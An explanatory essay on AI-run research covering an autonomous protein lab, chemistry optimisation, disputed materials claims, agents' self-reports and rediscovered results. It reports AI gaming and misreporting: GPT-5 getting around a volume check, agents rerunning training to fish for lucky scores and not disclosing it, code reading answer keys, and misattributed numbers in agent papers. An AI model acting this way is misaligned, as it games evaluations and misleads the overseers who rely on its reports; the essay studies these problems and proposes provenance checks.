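OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger loop, which Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They connected GPT-5, an August 2025 model since replaced by newer ones, to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston to make a protein more cheaply. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the machinery of cells without keeping the cells alive. Researchers break open bacteria, collect the contents, called the lysate, and add DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients.

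The test protein glows green, so the robots could estimate how much of it a mixture had made from its brightness. They converted brightness into grams per litre by comparing it with samples containing known amounts of the purified protein. The objective was

cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture / grams of protein per litre.

Each plastic plate had 384 wells and was used to test 78 mixtures, with four wells for each. Each well held 20 microlitres. The robots filled 9 microlitres with fixed amounts of lysate, DNA and a basic buffer, and GPT-5 chose what went into the other 11. Before the robots ran a design, software checked that its ingredients and volumes were permitted. Many designs failed, so the researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed.

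| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | No results yet, so GPT-5 relied on prior knowledge |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, a paper describing the best earlier recipe, better DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
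| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring guide, written by experts, for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

The paper reports 29,527 mixtures for these rounds, although its figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. For the whole project, it reports about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates over six months.

Only two of the 480 plates in the table had a fundamental design flaw. In one, GPT-5 got around a fixed-volume requirement and overfilled the wells, and the researchers then tightened the software check. In the other, a unit-conversion error left out every ingredient GPT-5 had chosen except glucose and ribose, and the wells made no protein.

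Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, bought the ingredients GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA and lysate after round 3. They also made the results more consistent. In the first round, GPT-5 noted in its laboratory notebook that copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%. The staff diluted some stock solutions and reformulated others so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. Incubation conditions still differed. Most plates incubated for 20 hours, but some stayed in for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and others had only six hours with shaking.

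### Where the 40% saving came from

The baseline recipe, which Olsen and colleagues published in August 2025, cost $698 per gram. The best new recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less. The table compares three of the six best new recipes with the baseline. The ± figures are standard deviations across copies of the same mixture.

| Recipe | Cost per gram in tubes | Protein in tubes (g/L) | Protein in 384-well plates (g/L) |
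|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and colleagues | $698 | 2.39 ± 0.28 | About 0.25 |
| Cheapest new recipe | $422 | 3.04 ± 0.30 | 0.29 ± 0.01 |
| Third cheapest | $430 | 3.04 ± 0.18 | 0.72 ± 0.38 |
| Fifth cheapest | $466 | 2.77 ± 0.19 | 0.78 ± 0.58 |

The search mainly used the small wells of plates, but the headline result comes from tubes, where the same mixtures make several times as much protein, probably because they get more oxygen. The plates thus served as a reduced model, and the tubes were the better test. Of the six finalists, the recipe that was cheapest in tubes made the least protein in plates. Without the retest in tubes, which people did by hand, the researchers could easily have picked a different winner.

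The three cheapest recipes are also too close to rank. With four copies, the best recipe's average of 3.04 g/L has an uncertainty of about 0.30 / √4 = 0.15 g/L. That is 5%, or about $20 per gram, while the first and third recipes differ by only $8. The gap to the baseline is far too large for this kind of error to explain.

It's less clear how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The new recipe produced 27% more protein per litre, and its cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,280. The published costs imply that cheaper ingredients account for only about $65 of that fall. The rest came from using less lysate (25% instead of 30%) and a little over half as much DNA, which together had made up more than 90% of the baseline's cost. The robots' standard protocol put these amounts into every well, so GPT-5 apparently wasn't responsible for this part of the saving.

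A mixture with less lysate and DNA still has to make enough protein, and GPT-5's task was to find ingredients that made this possible. But Ginkgo's staff had improved the lysate and DNA by then, and the comparison used Olsen and colleagues' published measurements. Making the older recipe in Boston with the improved lysate and DNA would have shown how much the new ingredients added.

Results improved sharply in round 4, when GPT-5 received internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and Olsen and colleagues' paper. The better lysate and DNA were also introduced in that round, so nobody can tell which change mattered most. There is some evidence that GPT-5 had useful prior knowledge. Before seeing the paper, it had suggested several ingredients central to the older recipe's low cost, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA.

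Smith and colleagues report no comparison with a conventional optimiser, which might also have done well with so many experiments. In an interview summarised in Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's Jason Kelly attributed the result to running many experiments in parallel around the clock, not to the system being smarter than scientists.

GPT-5 also looked for patterns in the results. In the last round, mixtures with spermidine, a cheap additive, yielded a median of 0.253 g/L, against 0.131 without it. GPT-5 may have added spermidine mostly to mixtures that were already good, so this doesn't prove that spermidine caused the difference. The researchers call such causal explanations plausible but in need of further experiments. A direct test would be to change only the spermidine in one mixture.

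The recipe may not suit other proteins. The researchers tried one of the finalists on 12 more proteins. A standard laboratory method detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the main result covers one protein and one system. It also notes that models able to improve laboratory work may affect biosecurity, which the company assesses under its own safety framework.

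All the researchers were current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the work. R&D World treated the work as one of the most concrete demonstrations so far of AI-run science, while The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* judged the results measurable but the limitations significant. Another laboratory could check the central claim fairly cheaply by making the old and new recipes side by side.

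### Language models and Bayesian optimisation in chemistry

A controlled comparison needs many repeated searches, which would be very expensive in a real laboratory. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) avoided this cost in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* by using six sets of reactions for which chemists had already measured every combination of ingredients. The researchers looked up the result of each proposed combination in a table. They ran 20 separate searches with each method on each set, and each search had 20 rounds.

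The study compared 18 language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all now out of date, with six versions of Bayesian optimisation. The best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five sets with a single objective. Their advantage was clearest when few of the many possible combinations were good. On the easiest set, random search typically found a nearly perfect reaction, so that set is a weak test of any method.

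Prior knowledge of chemistry probably explains much of the language models' advantage. MacKnight and colleagues gave some versions of Bayesian optimisation numerical descriptions of the chemicals, which improved results on one dataset and worsened them on two others. The language models also did well on a dataset published so recently that they probably hadn't memorised it, although it covered a very common type of reaction.

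The language models also explored more than Bayesian optimisation, which seems to contradict Redko and colleagues' finding that models stay close to the best point so far. But the two studies measured different things. MacKnight and colleagues calculated how evenly a search used the available options for each ingredient:

evenness = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n,

where pᵢ is the share of experiments that used option i, and n is the number of options. A search that splits its experiments equally between two of four solvents has an evenness of 0.5, and one that uses all four equally has 1. A model can get a high value by changing one ingredient at a time in a good recipe, so the search may still be local. Named chemicals also give a model reasons to try particular alternatives, which Redko and colleagues' unnamed coordinates didn't.

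Bayesian optimisation did better than the language models on the sixth set, where the aim was to make more of one product and less of another. Chemists had measured most recipes in this set about three times, and the results sometimes disagreed. A recipe that scored 80, 20 and 20, for example, has a best result of 80, an average of 40 and a worst result of 20. Bayesian optimisation generally won when the researchers judged recipes by their worst result. Some language models did about as well when the researchers used the average, and several did better when they used the best result. MacKnight and colleagues suspect that the models gave too much weight to single high measurements, which would make them vulnerable to lucky scores.

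Some models also proposed experiments they had already run, despite instructions not to, and these models tended to get stuck on poor recipes. A few lines of code could block these repeats.

The lookup tables contain real measurements, but they leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. No robot broke down, no ingredient ran out, and every proposal got an immediate result. In one set, the searches could also choose among 16 starting materials, and changing the starting material changes the product. A search could therefore raise the yield by switching to a product that is easier to make, whereas a chemist usually needs a particular one. MacKnight and colleagues say the next step is to test the models on new reactions whose best conditions nobody knows.

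### When the sample itself is in doubt

In the protein campaign, the robots recorded what they put into each well, and the question was how well the mixture worked. When researchers make a new solid by heating several powders together, they have to work out what they have made, because the result can be a mixture of substances. A sample can perform well even if they misidentify it.

Two well-known disputes show how this can happen, though neither involved a language-model agent searching alone. The A-Lab combined robots with models that had learned recipes from published papers, and a separate algorithm chose new recipes after failures. Microsoft's MatterGen is a diffusion model, which generates crystal structures by gradually turning random arrangements of atoms into orderly ones. People made and tested one of its proposals.

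In both cases, the evidence came mainly from X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which follow from

wavelength = 2 × distance between layers × sin(angle).

A powder's diffraction pattern has peaks that depend on how its atoms are arranged. To identify the powder, researchers propose a structure, calculate its pattern, and adjust details such as the spacing between atoms until the calculated peaks fit the measured ones. This procedure is called Rietveld refinement. A good fit shows that the proposed structure is possible, but another structure may fit just as well.

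Ordered and disordered versions of a crystal are especially easy to confuse. In an ordered version, a row of metal atoms might repeat every three atoms as tantalum, chromium, chromium. In a disordered version with the same composition, each position has a one-in-three chance of holding tantalum, so every position looks the same on average. The longer repeat in the ordered version can add peaks to the X-ray pattern, but these may be almost invisible if the two metals have similar numbers of electrons, as iron and manganese do.

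### The A-Lab's disputed compounds

According to Chemistry World, the A-Lab's researchers reported in November 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. A machine-learning model used each sample's X-ray pattern to propose which substances the sample contained, and automated Rietveld refinement checked the answer. Since nobody had measured patterns for the target materials, the software used patterns calculated from predicted structures. It counted a synthesis as a success when the target made up more than half of the sample.

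Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all the claimed compounds, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. Some of the automated fits were very poor, and in other samples a mixture of known substances explained the pattern better. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. The database of predicted materials listed only ordered structures, so an ordered version of a known disordered material was counted as new.

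Leeman and colleagues argue that the main mistake was to look only for evidence that the target was present. Before claiming a new material, researchers should check whether the starting powders and every known substance that could have formed from them could explain the pattern without it. They should also measure the composition by another method, preferably on a pure sample, because chemical analysis of a mixture gives only an average.

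Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, soon conceded that a person could do a better refinement, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. But he maintained that the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) replied formally in January 2026 with *Author Correction*, which acknowledged the concerns about novelty and identification. They explained that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science".

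Szymanski and colleagues had also refined the patterns again by hand. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and found the evidence for four others inconclusive, which left 36 successes out of 57. Reviewers checked this new analysis.

The correction largely supports the critics on novelty, but it doesn't accept that the A-Lab failed to make its targets. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as the target, because the calculations can't represent disorder directly. Under that rule, the A-Lab can succeed by making a material that chemists already knew. The rule doesn't resolve every case, though, because Leeman and colleagues thought that some samples didn't contain the target in any form.

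### Was MatterGen's compound already known?

MatterGen's researchers used it to search for materials that are hard to compress, and it generated TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. They made a sample and measured its bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, which was within 20% of the prediction, according to *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025). The team reported that the sample was a disordered version of the proposed crystal, with the same ratio of tantalum to chromium.

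Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that this material was already known. In the early 1970s, chemists described a compound with the same crystal structure and equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and that compound was in the data MatterGen used to check for novelty. The two metals can replace each other over a wide range of proportions, so a compound with a new ratio still belongs to a known series.

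Juelsholt also refitted the published X-ray data and found a different composition from the one reported, with tantalum making up about 43% of the sample's metal atoms instead of the intended 33%. That is closer to the known compound's 50%. The original fit had set the atoms' vibration to zero, which is physically impossible. Vibration weakens the peaks, and so does replacing tantalum with chromium, which has fewer electrons. A fit that leaves out vibration can therefore match the weakened peaks by underestimating the amount of tantalum.

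Juelsholt's version fits the data better, but it depends on a correction for an X-ray instrument whose details the original paper didn't give. Juelsholt accepts that the new composition could also be wrong and suggests measuring the sample again. But the case for a known crystal structure doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

Juelsholt didn't contact the MatterGen team before publishing the paper, so they had no chance to respond in it. They did know that disorder could cause this kind of error. Microsoft's *MatterGen* discusses the problem, and the team's software tried to match ordered predictions with known disordered materials. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, a 2026 review, cites Juelsholt's analysis as a sign that disorder is still difficult for such systems.

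The measured bulk modulus of 169 gigapascals still supports MatterGen's prediction of a stiff material, because the sample resisted compression that strongly whatever its formula. But Juelsholt estimated that a tenth of the sample's weight was chromium oxide, an impurity, so the value is for a mixture. Earlier researchers had also reported a higher value, 181 gigapascals, for the known compound with equal amounts of the two metals.

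## Can the agent's own account of its results be believed?

The A-Lab's critics mostly accepted its measurements but disputed what the researchers said about them. An agent's report can also be wrong even if every score is right. The evaluator produces the scores, but the agent often writes the report, and it can make mistakes in choosing which results to mention and how to describe them.

In the search for a light wooden beam, the log contains a valid beam that weighs 3.0 kilograms and sags 9.3 millimetres, and a rejected one that weighs 2.8 kilograms and sags 11.0 millimetres. The agent could mix the two and report a 2.8-kilogram beam that sags 9.3 millimetres. Both numbers are in the log, and the beam seems to meet the 10-millimetre limit, but the evaluator never scored such a beam.

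### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) calls a number misattributed when it exists in the agent's output files but belongs to a different experiment, measurement or run from the one the agent's paper describes. A fabricated number, by contrast, comes from no experiment.

In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. The agents ran their own computer experiments and submitted all their files. GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 submissions, and only 21 passed its integrity check.

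Most failures were mismatches between the paper and what the agent had done. Papers failed 52% of the judge's checks on whether their descriptions matched the code, and 38% of the checks on whether their numbers could be traced. One paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the agent had made 320, and another reported ten repeats when the agent had run nine. Outright cheating, such as typing a result into the code, accounted for very few failures.

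To trace the unsupported numbers, the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Among the other 211, 158 had a proper source, 47 were misattributed, and six had no source in the files. After they corrected for how they had picked the sample, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones. The agent may not have invented even the six without a source, because some were quotations from earlier papers and it may have calculated others without saving them.

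| What the paper reported | What the number really was |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The baseline's result |
| An average over three runs | The result of one run |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | The 1.57 seconds that one step took |

The study's figures imply that between a quarter and a third of all the results in these papers lacked a proper source.

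The obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for each reported number. This test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere. If a file holds 2,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random number with three decimal places has about an 86% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰) of matching at least one of them.

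### Matching the label as well as the value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that also compares the words around each number. It uses no language model and works like this:

1. It collects the numerical results in the paper, each with the surrounding text or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. It collects every number in the result files, with its label and file name. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, since a number in the agent's own prose isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
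3. For each result in the paper, it finds the file entries that round to the same value.
4. It scores each matching entry by how many words the two contexts share.
5. It repeats the search with ten wrong values close to the real one. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

The word score is

score = shared / √(all × claim),

where "shared" is the number of words that appear in both contexts, "all" is the number that appear in either, and "claim" is the number in the paper's context. Suppose the sentence in the paper has nine relevant words and the file entry has four. If they share three, the score is 3 / √(10 × 9), or 0.32. If they share only one, it is 1 / √(12 × 9), or 0.10. The checker certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of all ten wrong values.

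In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", and the checker certified it. In another, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify it. The people labelling the numbers agreed with the checker in both cases.

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 had a proper source. The checker relies mainly on the word comparison to catch misattribution, and uses the wrong values to guard against coincidence. Without them, it would have certified 19% of deliberately false numbers instead of 1.3%.

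Because the checker is this cautious, it certifies only about a quarter of the results in a paper. Most of the numbers it rejects have a proper source (57% in one sample and 72% in the other). A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check a number by hand, but it doesn't justify accusing anyone of inventing it.

Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, accepted 95% of the properly sourced numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. The checker accepted seven of the unsupported numbers. Of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted in the part of the sample set aside for testing, 51 were properly sourced.

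The checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% of those from each of the other seven agents. GPT-6 Astra was also the benchmark's judge, which raises the possibility that favouritism explains its high integrity score as an author. That is less likely because the checker's result involves no judge, and because Claude Opus 5.5 also ranked OpenAI's agents first in a second round of judging. But of 30 papers, Opus passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra passed six, so a single judge's pass rate is weak evidence on its own.

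A correct headline number is also weak evidence about the rest of a paper. The judge rated the agent running on Opus 5.5 highly, and its headline numbers were usually right, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in its papers. Some of the uncertified numbers were values the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

### Correct numbers, misleading reports

A report can mislead even if every number in it has the right source. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training language models. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved in a paper neither model had seen.

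When the agents got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention its own. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human researchers' gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training.

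A provenance checker could certify the winning scores, because each one came from the reported run. The reader also needs to know how many attempts the agent made, to allow for luck in the best score.

An agent can also report a result accurately but misunderstand it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. They graded the work against the requirements an employee would have to meet, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

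Newer models still fell short in November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's work and none met the standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

### Can agents check one another?

The broadest test of agents' own accounts is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, with researchers from MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and many other institutions. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat system, and wrote 936 studies. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments trained or examined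 small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Such a ledger lets a checker look up where a number came from instead of guessing from nearby words. Agents also recomputed the main findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. The agents also reported failures freely, claiming support for the main hypothesis in only 22.6% of all the studies. Fable 5 and Sol behaved very differently, perhaps because the incentives were different. Epoch AI asked for a method that beat a strong baseline, whereas the agents in this community got as much credit for negative results as for positive ones.

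One laboratory founded a journal in the last week, with agents as editors and referees. Its 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total. The referees read only the text and were poor at telling sound papers from flawed ones. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions acknowledged the limitation.

Reviews became much more useful when agents read the code. The agent editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. For example, one program looked up the answer key, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor's warning led another agent to check its own submission, where it found leaked answers. Without them, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

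A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into short programs and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 (about half) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 (a fifth) of the 120 they had called minor. An author couldn't have told which criticisms would overturn the conclusion without running the programs.

The agents were weaker at interpretation. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect, although a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real one. Some agents also made the same kind of mistake as GPT-6 Astra in Epoch's pilot experiment when they plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described the plot as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

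### Careful work, few new ideas

Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues also compared 202 of the studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated each text on a ten-point scale with its authorship hidden. According to Maier, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for how well their claims matched the evidence, and 0.39 points lower for novelty.

These ratings deserve some caution because the Gemini models judged only the text, and all 21 text-only judges in another part of the study failed a simple test with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for repeating experiments. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did about as well as the human ones.

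The difference in new ideas was clearer in continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The researchers compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers.

| Share of papers that | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

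The human papers had all been accepted at leading conferences, which tend to select for these qualities, while the agents' studies had not been through any such selection. A fairer comparison would include rejected human papers and would probably show a smaller gap. Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves and stopped there.

In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on a design that scored well early instead of exploring. A group of agents can therefore behave like a single agent that keeps refining its first good design.

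### Logs, recomputed scores and reruns

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to detect. The software that runs the evaluator should write the log, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. Every candidate needs an entry with its complete input file, the simulator's version and random seed, the raw output, and the verdict. The log should include candidates that crashed or broke a constraint, because without them nobody can count the attempts.

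Someone other than the agent can then check the report in three stages:

1. Look up each number in the report by its candidate's entry in the log. This would expose the imaginary 2.8-kilogram beam immediately.
2. Recompute the scores from the raw output. In the stent study, this would mean calculating Q again from the strains in the metal instead of copying it from the agent's summary.
3. Run the simulator again on the winning candidate and the baseline, on a different computer if possible.

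Rerunning the simulations often takes little time. Repeating all 50 in one of the office-building searches would take about six minutes. Repeating the stent search would take about 30 hours, but rerunning only the original and final designs would take about four hours.

Simulating the candidates again checks their scores, but not how well the agent searches. Checking a claim that an agent typically needs 18 simulations, for instance, requires running new searches from the start, because a language model may propose different designs each time.

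An agent's results can be reproducible even when its main conclusion is wrong. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran five papers by research agents and reproduced the reported numbers in all of them, but asked for major revisions to four, mostly because of how the agents had interpreted their results. In a control that one agent had planned, shuffled data changed the result as much as the real data did, but the agent still presented the change as a finding in its abstract. Another agent used the same database to make its labels and to check them.

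A reviewing agent can also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) summarises Yue Shen's account of a protein-design competition, in which a separate reviewing agent helped but couldn't guarantee correct work because the agents shared assumptions. Many of the 936 agents ran on the same families of models and had the same blind spots. A person or a different model might catch more mistakes, provided they get the original problem as well as the agent's files.

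A reviewer needs the original problem because an agent can accurately report a simulation that was set up wrongly. One weaker model was supposed to simulate a metal bar being stretched but applied no pulling force. The log, the recomputed strain and a rerun would all have agreed. To find the error, a reviewer would have to compare the force in the input file with the one in the problem statement, or notice that a bar under load should stretch.

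## How can one tell a discovery from a rediscovery?

A result can pass all of these checks and still be a rediscovery. An evaluator calculates the score from the candidate alone, so a design's novelty doesn't affect its score. For example, the formulas for the wooden beam take a width and a height, and they give the same mass and sag whether an agent worked out those dimensions or copied them from a carpentry manual.

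A candidate that beats every earlier score must differ from the earlier candidates. But someone has to supply the list of earlier scores, and the comparison is only as reliable as that list.

### Four meanings of "new"

People who call a result new may mean any of four things.

| The result is absent from | It fails if | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The instructions, or a web page the agent opened, contained the answer | Anyone with the complete log |
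| The training data | The model had read the answer during training | The company that trained the model |
| The published record | A paper, patent or database already has it | Anyone, though no search is complete |
| The unpublished work of others | Another group has it in drafts or notebooks | The people who hold the drafts |

A result can be missing from a model's training data even though it has already been published. AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles appeared in May 2025, after the training data of the Gemini 2.5 models ended. If one of those models had later found the same packing without using the web, finding it would have been impressive as search, but the packing would not have been a new record.

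What counts as a discovery depends on the claim. A journal or patent office cares whether the result is already in the published record. Testing whether a model can find things out on its own requires ruling out that the prompt or training data supplied the answer. A model could pass this test even with an answer that was published long ago.

### Ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

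Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems. On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the work, accepted that the model had found only existing solutions, but argued that this was useful because the mathematical literature is so hard to search. That seems right, since a paper may prove a result in different terms, or as a side remark, without mentioning Erdős. The search corrected the website, and the mistake was presenting the solutions it found as new. AI systems have since solved many open problems with proofs that a computer can check, so this episode doesn't show what they can do now.

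### A Maya site that was already on the map

A similar mistake happened in November 2026. Pietro Miotti, an AI researcher at Google, had agents examine NASA's lidar data, laser measurements that can reveal the shape of the ground under a forest. The agents picked out a Maya site in Mexico that, Miotti wrote, nobody had reported before "as far as anyone can tell".

*AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the archaeologist Sarah Parcak then pointed out that Francisco Estrada-Belli of Tulane University had already published the site. Estrada-Belli's team had analysed NASA lidar data covering 95,000 square kilometres in a 2025 paper, and he shared images of the site with Parcak. Miotti then conceded that the agents had missed the earlier work in their literature search and had "rediscovered it rather than discovered it".

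Miotti had made some effort to check whether the site was already known. The agents had searched the literature, and the Mexican government had replied to an enquiry within 72 hours of the original idea. The site wasn't in the government's database, but as Parcak said, that doesn't mean a site is unknown.

A survey of that size can map far more structures than its text describes, which may be why the literature search failed. If so, the agents needed to compare the site's coordinates with the survey's data, or Miotti needed to ask someone who had worked on the survey.

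### When 48 is a record and when it isn't

In the matrix-multiplication case, the dispute was about what the record was. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 matrices, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

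In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and in 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the number to 46. In May 2025 Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had found a method that needs 48, and described it as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years.

Winograd's method replaces a sum of two products:

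a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

For example, 2 × 5 + 3 × 4 = 22, and the right-hand side gives 6 × 8 − 2 × 3 − 5 × 4 = 22. The right-hand side takes three multiplications instead of two, but a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second, so each can be computed once and reused for a whole row or column of the answer. The 16 entries need two new products each, or 32 in all. The four rows and four columns also need two each, which adds 16, for a total of 48.

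Multiplying out the brackets gives the term b₂a₂, whereas the original sum contains a₂b₂. The two are equal for ordinary numbers, which commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Matrices generally don't commute, so the two can differ.

A fast method for small matrices is most useful as a building block for large ones. For instance, a 16×16 matrix can be treated as a 4×4 grid of 4×4 blocks. AlphaEvolve's method works on these blocks, so applying it at both levels takes 48 × 48 = 2,304 multiplications, compared with 2,401 for Strassen's method and 4,096 for the school method. Winograd's formula fails on the blocks because it relies on swapping the order of multiplication, which can change the product of two matrices.

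AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices in 48 multiplications was new for entries that need not commute, which is the problem Novikov and colleagues had set it. A 48-multiplication method for entries that do commute was already 57 years old, so a reader who saw only "4×4 matrices in 48 multiplications" could reasonably think the result was a rediscovery. Whether a method is new also depends on the kind of numbers it works with. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had reached 47 multiplications in 2022, but only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, and within weeks of its announcement Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication method that doesn't need them.

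### The enzymes that two groups noticed

A literature search cannot find unpublished work. On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that agents running on its Claude models had found a new system in the DNA of viruses. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the system to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists first noticed as odd repeats in DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

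The agents looked for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One report described an enzyme from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene was next to a partner gene and a long row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

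Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so Anthropic claimed that only the repeats and the partner gene were new. In laboratory tests, the repeats produced separate pieces of RNA during an infection. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published this work but had shared it with Claude while writing code and drafting manuscripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mestre worried Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that many researchers knew about these systems.

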